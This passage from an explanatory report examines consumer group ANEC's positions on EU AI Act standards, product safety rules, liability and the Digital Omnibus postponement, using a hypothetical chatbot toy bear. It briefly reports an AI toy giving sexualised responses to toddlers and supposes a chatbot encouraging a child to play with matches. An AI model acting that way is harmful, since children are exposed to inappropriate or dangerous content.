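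The regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026 would partly meet these demands, notably on participation and free access, but other provisions could be a problem for ANEC. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that companies could use interim outputs to support their claims of conformity, and that other standards organisations could contribute where needs are urgent or highly specialised. ANEC accepts alternatives to full standards only as a last resort and with full stakeholder involvement. The proposal would also create an Expert Centre on European Standardisation for strategic steering and coordination across policies, which is different from checking whether a standard respects the Charter.

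The text is now before the European Parliament and the Council, and interest groups are still lobbying. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December with two other business associations, welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small firms. Even if the new law passes quickly, it will probably come too late to influence the drafting of most AI Act standards.

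### International standards

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, run a joint AI committee, SC 42. Under cooperation agreements, CEN and CENELEC can adopt its standards as European ones. In 2021 ANEC asked them not to do so automatically, because international texts might not reflect European values and principles. The 2025 factsheet adds that consumers and civil society have little part in international work, while non-democratic countries and powerful global companies have strong influence.

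The clearest evidence for caution is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management that the Commission ruled unsuitable for Article 17. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while ISO management standards treat it as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation. Turning away some reliable borrowers may be a small business risk for the invented lender but could seriously harm those borrowers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the aims also differ, since ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company set up an AI management system, whereas the Act requires a quality management system focused on legal compliance.

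This finding supports ANEC's view that Europe should examine each text before adopting it. It doesn't support the stronger claim about undemocratic influence, since two competent groups with different purposes can define risk differently. The finding also suggests that the Commission's existing checks can catch a basic mismatch.

The Commission says it prefers to use international standards where they fit, and there is a good case for doing so. A company that sells in several markets can run one set of tests instead of several, and European committees with too few experts don't have to write everything themselves. JTC 21 is developing several standards in parallel with SC 42, which leads the work. ETUC lists projects on system logging, evaluating the accuracy of language processing, and using statistical methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

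These subjects look more technical than fairness, and ANEC's objection is weaker where a standard only describes how to measure something. But logging is not entirely neutral, because what the hypothetical lender's system records determines whether an investigator can later find out why the lender refused someone a loan.

ANEC also has less access at international level because its right to a seat covers only CEN and CENELEC. The Commission acknowledges that the recognised stakeholder organisations still struggle to contribute to international standards. When SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025, none of the contributors to the Inclusiveness Newsletter could attend, so they relied on the meeting documents.

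ANEC and BEUC would still let CEN and CENELEC adopt international texts after a review and, if necessary, a European revision. The Commission would state in each request whether the drafting must stay within the European system. If ISO and IEC took the lead, the recognised organisations could receive automatic seats on the international committee. This moderate proposal would address the problem of access directly, but the EU cannot impose it on ISO and IEC, whose members come from all over the world.

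### Common specifications

The Commission can also write technical rules itself, called common specifications. ANEC accepted these in 2021 as a fallback, because the standards bodies can refuse a request, leaving the law without harmonised standards to support it. In return, ANEC wanted the Commission to consult stakeholders extensively, beyond the usual procedure in which a committee of member states examines the Commission's draft.

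The adopted Act partly meets this condition. Under Article 41, the Commission may adopt common specifications if, for example, the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes both civil society and industry. Companies that follow common specifications receive the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a cited standard.

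For questions like the lender's gap, the advantage of this route is that a public institution would set the limit and answer for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has recommended common specifications for safety and rights concerns that harmonised standards fail to cover. The disadvantage for ANEC is that it would be one of several parties consulted and would not take part in the drafting.

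In February 2026 the European Commission had no plans to use common specifications for the AI Act. Its October proposal for a new Regulation would clarify when it can use them in general, as a back-up when full standards are not ready.

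## AI in consumer products and the postponed high-risk rules

A standard on bias or human oversight protects consumers only if the AI Act's strict requirements apply to the products they buy. In 2021 ANEC argued that most AI products would be sold without an independent check of their AI.

The Commission's proposal treated AI in a product as high-risk if it met two conditions, which the adopted Act keeps. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed EU product laws, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an independent body to assess the product. ANEC objected to this reliance on existing product laws because legislators had considered mechanical, electrical or chemical hazards, not software, when deciding which products manufacturers could assess themselves. As a result, ANEC argued, most AI toys and connected appliances would undergo only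 self-assessment, even where they posed a high risk.

Some product laws never require an independent assessment, so AI in those products is not high-risk under this rule and does not have to meet the Act's strict requirements. Others require one but exempt manufacturers that follow harmonised standards. AI in those products can be high-risk, but these manufacturers can still assess it themselves.

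In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) reported that a plush toy for toddlers had given sexualised responses to questions. It was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. A toy like this could pass every traditional test of its seams, dyes and battery.

### A talking bear under the old and new rules

Suppose a company sells a plush bear for four-year-olds that has a microphone, an internet connection and a chatbot. Under the 2009 toy directive, the company could do its own assessment of the bear if it followed harmonised standards that covered all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, it needed an assessment by a notified body. In 2021 the company could have argued that a law with such an exemption doesn't "require" independent assessment, and that the bear's AI was therefore not high-risk.

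*Regulation (EU) 2025/2509*, the new toy safety law, rules out that argument. A toy whose AI is a safety component stays high-risk even if the manufacturer uses the exemption. The regulation applies from 1 August 2030 and sets no specific requirements for AI hazards, which it leaves to the AI Act.

The company may still be able to avoid a notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that a manufacturer can still have the option to assess its own product when that product is high-risk. To use that option, the company must have followed harmonised standards or common specifications for all the Act's requirements on the AI system itself, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The quality management standard cited in October 2026 covers none of these, so if the high-risk rules applied today, a notified body would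 have to assess the bear.

The 2021 proposal already contained this condition, so following the toy standards alone would never have been enough for a toy whose AI counts as high-risk. This weakens ANEC's argument about those toys. The argument is stronger for AI outside the high-risk class, which might well include the bear's chatbot.

The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and the provider determines that purpose. AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or similar functions doesn't qualify. However, AI still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

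The company will probably say that its chatbot is meant to entertain. A regulator could reply that a chatbot that encourages a child to play with matches has malfunctioned dangerously. The company might answer that the model worked as designed and merely produced a bad sentence. The outcome is unclear, particularly if the harm is psychological. The definition also gives companies a reason not to add safety filters. A separate AI filter that blocks harmful conversations clearly has a safety function and could make the bear high-risk, while a competitor's toy without one has a better chance of staying outside the class.

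A toy bear outside the high-risk class still has to be safe. The new toy law has a general safety requirement for hazards that its specific rules do not cover, and manufacturers of connected toys should consider risks to mental health where appropriate. Authorities can act against a dangerous toy even if it meets the specific requirements. Because the bear talks and connects to the internet, EU cybersecurity law also requires an independent assessment unless the company has followed suitable standards or obtained suitable certification. That assessment covers hacking but not what the bear says to a child. The company itself would assess the bear's conversation before sale, and an authority would probably examine it only after something had gone wrong.

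### ANEC's remedies and the adopted law

ANEC set out most of its position in September 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act. ANEC (2020) supported the broadest of the Commission's options, a law with mandatory requirements for all AI applications and stricter ones for high-risk uses. The assessment of each system would consider how likely and how immediate the harm was, and would cover risks to mental health and from a lost connection. ANEC also asked for six consumer rights covering all AI systems, including rights to an explanation, fairness and access to justice.

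In the 2021 paper, ANEC moved those rights to a footnote, referred readers to BEUC for the details, and focused on the clauses that affected products. It kept the main principle, warning that any AI system can cause harm and that regulating only a limited group of systems "can result in dangerous systems slipping through". In 2023, ANEC commented on the amendments that two European Parliament committees had agreed.

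The adopted Act does not follow the principle. It bans some practices, imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems and requires transparency from certain others, such as chatbots, but places few or no specific duties on most AI. The right to an explanation covers only certain decisions based on high-risk systems. This approach can reasonably be defended, since a spelling checker, for example, doesn't need a safety file. Under ANEC's proposal, duties would have varied with risk, so a spelling checker might not have needed one either, but someone would have had to assess every system to determine which duties applied.

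ANEC's other main request was that manufacturers, who normally assess a product for its "intended use", consider its "foreseeable use", taking account of human behaviour, the product's presentation and its interaction with other products. ANEC argued that a product should not cause harm in any reasonably foreseeable use, whether or not the manufacturer intended that use. Even if the manual describes the bear as a storytelling toy, a four-year-old might tell it a secret or ask it whether a berry is safe to eat, and neither would be misuse.

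The Act partly meets this request by requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". But the provider's stated purpose also helps determine whether a system is high-risk, and the Omnibus made that purpose more important. Toy law is closer to ANEC's view because it takes foreseeable use and children's behaviour into account.

ANEC also asked legislators to add the Low Voltage Directive, which covers the electrical safety of many household appliances, to the Act's list of product laws. It expected many AI products to be domestic robots or automated home systems. The adopted list omits the directive, but adding it would have achieved little by itself. The Low Voltage Directive lets manufacturers assess all their products themselves, so AI in those products would still have failed the Act's second condition. The request makes sense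 only together with ANEC's larger proposal, which was to assess the risks of all AI products and then choose a suitable form of conformity assessment for each. (ANEC did not ask for a notified body to test every product.)

Many connected appliances fall under the Radio Equipment Directive, which is on the list. The Omnibus closed a possible route to high-risk status for AI in these products by no longer counting independent assessments required solely because of radio interference or other risks unrelated to health and safety.

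ANEC wanted the AI Act to refer explicitly to the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to take temporary protective measures before they have definitive proof of harm. No article of the Act states the principle, though authorities can order corrective action against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The new toy regulation does refer to the principle, in Article 1.

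The CE marking is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law, but ANEC argued that consumers mistake it for a mark meant for them. ANEC wanted to move it to the technical file that manufacturers keep for authorities. The AI Act and the toy regulation both keep it visible. A parent who sees it on a toy bear with a chatbot can't tell whether an independent body examined the chatbot or the company did its own assessment. The toy regulation also introduces a digital product passport, which shoppers can open by scanning a code. In BEUC's *Ensuring Safe and Fair Play for Children* (2023), ANEC and BEUC welcomed the passport as a way to reduce the number of unsafe toys on the market.

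ANEC got more of what it wanted on access for inspectors. In 2020 it asked that assessors be able to see a system's algorithms, code and data. The adopted Act allows market surveillance authorities to obtain the documentation and datasets of high-risk systems and, under stricter conditions, their source code.

### Liability when an AI product causes harm

ANEC has written little about liability. In its 2020 and 2021 papers, it used the same sentence to ask for updated product liability rules to protect consumers who have problems with their digital goods. In the 2021 paper, it left redress to BEUC.

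The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. If the bear injures a child, the family must prove that the bear was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. Compensation can include medically recognised psychological harm, which is important for a toy whose main hazard may be what it says.

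A court must also presume that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, unless the company shows otherwise. The bear's classification therefore matters after an accident as well as before sale. If its chatbot is high-risk, the family can probably rely on breaches of the AI Act's requirements. If it is not, or if those requirements do not yet apply, the family has fewer specific rules to rely on.

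The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, required courts to presume a link between the fault and the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal matters less in the case of the bear than for the invented lender's rejected applicants, because the revised Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. Those applicants must rely on equality law and national liability rules.

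ANEC's request covered only digital goods, and the revised directive largely meets it. Many others, including BEUC, had made the same request, so the outcome is weak evidence of ANEC's influence.

### The missed deadline

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to have the AI Act standards ready by August 2025. Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that they expected the work to extend into 2026. The Act's requirements for the high-risk uses in its Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. By autumn 2025 the Commission was considering a postponement.

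ANEC (2025) opposed postponing the high-risk rules. In its reply to the Commission's consultation, it argued that harmonised standards are voluntary tools and "not a precondition for legal obligations". It said that the Act already sets out principles, risk categories and duties, and that companies are used to working under rules while standards develop. It added that consumers already face the risks, and that a delay would damage the EU's credibility by suggesting that problems in standardisation can hold up EU law.

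ANEC accepted that the subject was technically complex, but also attributed the delay to a lack of understanding of what the standards should contain and how to draft them, "obfuscation" on the same points, and an inefficient management system. It said it had been raising these concerns for two years.

ANEC takes part in the drafting, so its account deserves some weight. The problems the Commission found in its February 2025 review fit the complaint about poor understanding. Obfuscation is a more serious charge because it implies that some participants deliberately made the task less clear. ANEC did not name them or give an example, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

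Start-ups made the opposite case to the same consultation. The European AI Forum argued in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) that even standards published in early 2026 would leave companies only a couple of months to adopt them, while adoption takes at least twelve. It estimated that preparing a high-risk system for compliance can cost tens of thousands of euros, which a small firm without a legal department can hardly afford to spend on a wrong guess. The forum asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months and early access to near-final drafts. Its members stood to gain from a delay, and it did not name the studies behind the twelve-month figure. But the timing problem was real, since the Commission had not cited any AI Act standards by 2 August 2026.

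ANEC is right about the law for most Annex III systems. The hypothetical lender can assess its own system without a harmonised standard, but it would have to decide for itself how much bias is too much. ANEC demands measurable requirements to remove this kind of uncertainty. Still, the uncertainty is a stronger argument for clear guidance than for a delay, because a standard may not settle the question either.

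ANEC's argument is weaker for products like the bear. Without cited standards, a company has to take a high-risk toy to a notified body, and EU countries were late in setting up the authorities and procedures for conformity assessment. A company that was ready to comply might therefore have been unable to find anyone to certify its product. ANEC's reply does not address this problem. Postponing only the rules for products, which were due to start later anyway, could have solved it.

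### What the Digital Omnibus decided

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's approval of the Omnibus on 16 June 2026. The Council approved it on 29 June. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and guidance, delays in setting up national authorities, and the extra cost to companies.

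ANEC lost on the postponement, but the final text sets fixed dates, which is closer to its view. The Commission had proposed that the requirements start to apply a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Now, if the standards are late again, the requirements will apply without them unless the legislators amend the law once more.

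The dispute over products was more intense. Parliament wanted to delete Section A of the Act's Annex I, which lists the product laws whose high-risk AI must meet the Act's requirements directly. AI in toys, medical devices, lifts and other products would then have depended on each product's own law. The *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which ANEC signed with BEUC and 30 other organisations, asked the legislators on 8 April to keep the section. It argued that product laws do not explicitly address many AI risks, and that restoring the protection would mean amending about twelve of those laws. The new toy regulation, for example, relies on the AI Act to address AI hazards.

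Doctors, hospitals and digital rights groups signed the letter, as did TÜV Verband and TIC Council, which represent testing and certification companies. Those companies could lose business if fewer products needed an AI assessment, so they had a commercial reason to object, though this does not make the argument wrong.

The second letter, BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 5 May and has only four signatories: ANEC, BEUC, 5Rights and the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office. By then the negotiators were discussing compromises, and the letter took a harder line, opposing any change to Annex I or to the classification rules, "however limited".

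Under the compromise, toys and medical devices stay in Section A, as the letters asked, but machinery moves to Section B. Most of the Act therefore no longer applies directly to AI in products such as robotic lawnmowers. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those for the AI Act. The compromise also narrows the definition of a safety component, which the second letter opposed.

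For the remaining products, the Omnibus created a mechanism for handling overlaps between the AI Act and product laws. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives at least as much protection as a particular requirement of the Act. It can then limit that requirement for the products concerned, if overall protection does not fall. Parliament and the Council can each block its decision. The mechanism should have little effect on toys for now, because toy law has no specific AI requirements and so can hardly match the Act's. Medical device law already has detailed rules on risk management and clinical evidence, which gives manufacturers a better case for limiting the Act's requirements and makes the Commission's decision more important for patients.

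These changes give ANEC more standardisation work to follow. The Commission must now ask the standardisation organisations for texts that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the law covering their products. AI requirements for machinery will also need standards.

Critics on both sides dislike the outcome. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by several rights groups, objects that machinery law was written for physical safety and may miss effects on workers' autonomy and rights. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) considers the Act too demanding and the changes mostly cosmetic, since the EU has only given itself more time. Both are partly right, because the Omnibus left the main requirements for high-risk systems largely intact and delayed the protection they offer.

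Some products may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. If the company sells the first unit of its bear before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The company may update the chatbot many times in those years, and regulators will have to decide which updates count as a significant change. ANEC raised a similar problem in 2021, when it doubted that providers could fully predict and control how a learning system would change after its assessment.
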